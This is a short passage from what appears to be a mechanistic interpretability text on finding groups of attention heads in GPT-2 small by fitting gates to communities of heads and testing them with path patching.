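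Masks and gates show which heads a task needs, but not how the computation is divided among them. Co-variation could suggest smaller groups within this set of heads. A researcher could also fit one gate per community instead of one per head, which for GPT-2 small would reduce the number of gates from 144 to perhaps five. If a community's gate stayed near 1 for one task but moved in whichever direction it was pushed for others, this would be good evidence that the community has a specific function. Interactions and path patching could then test whether its heads work together.
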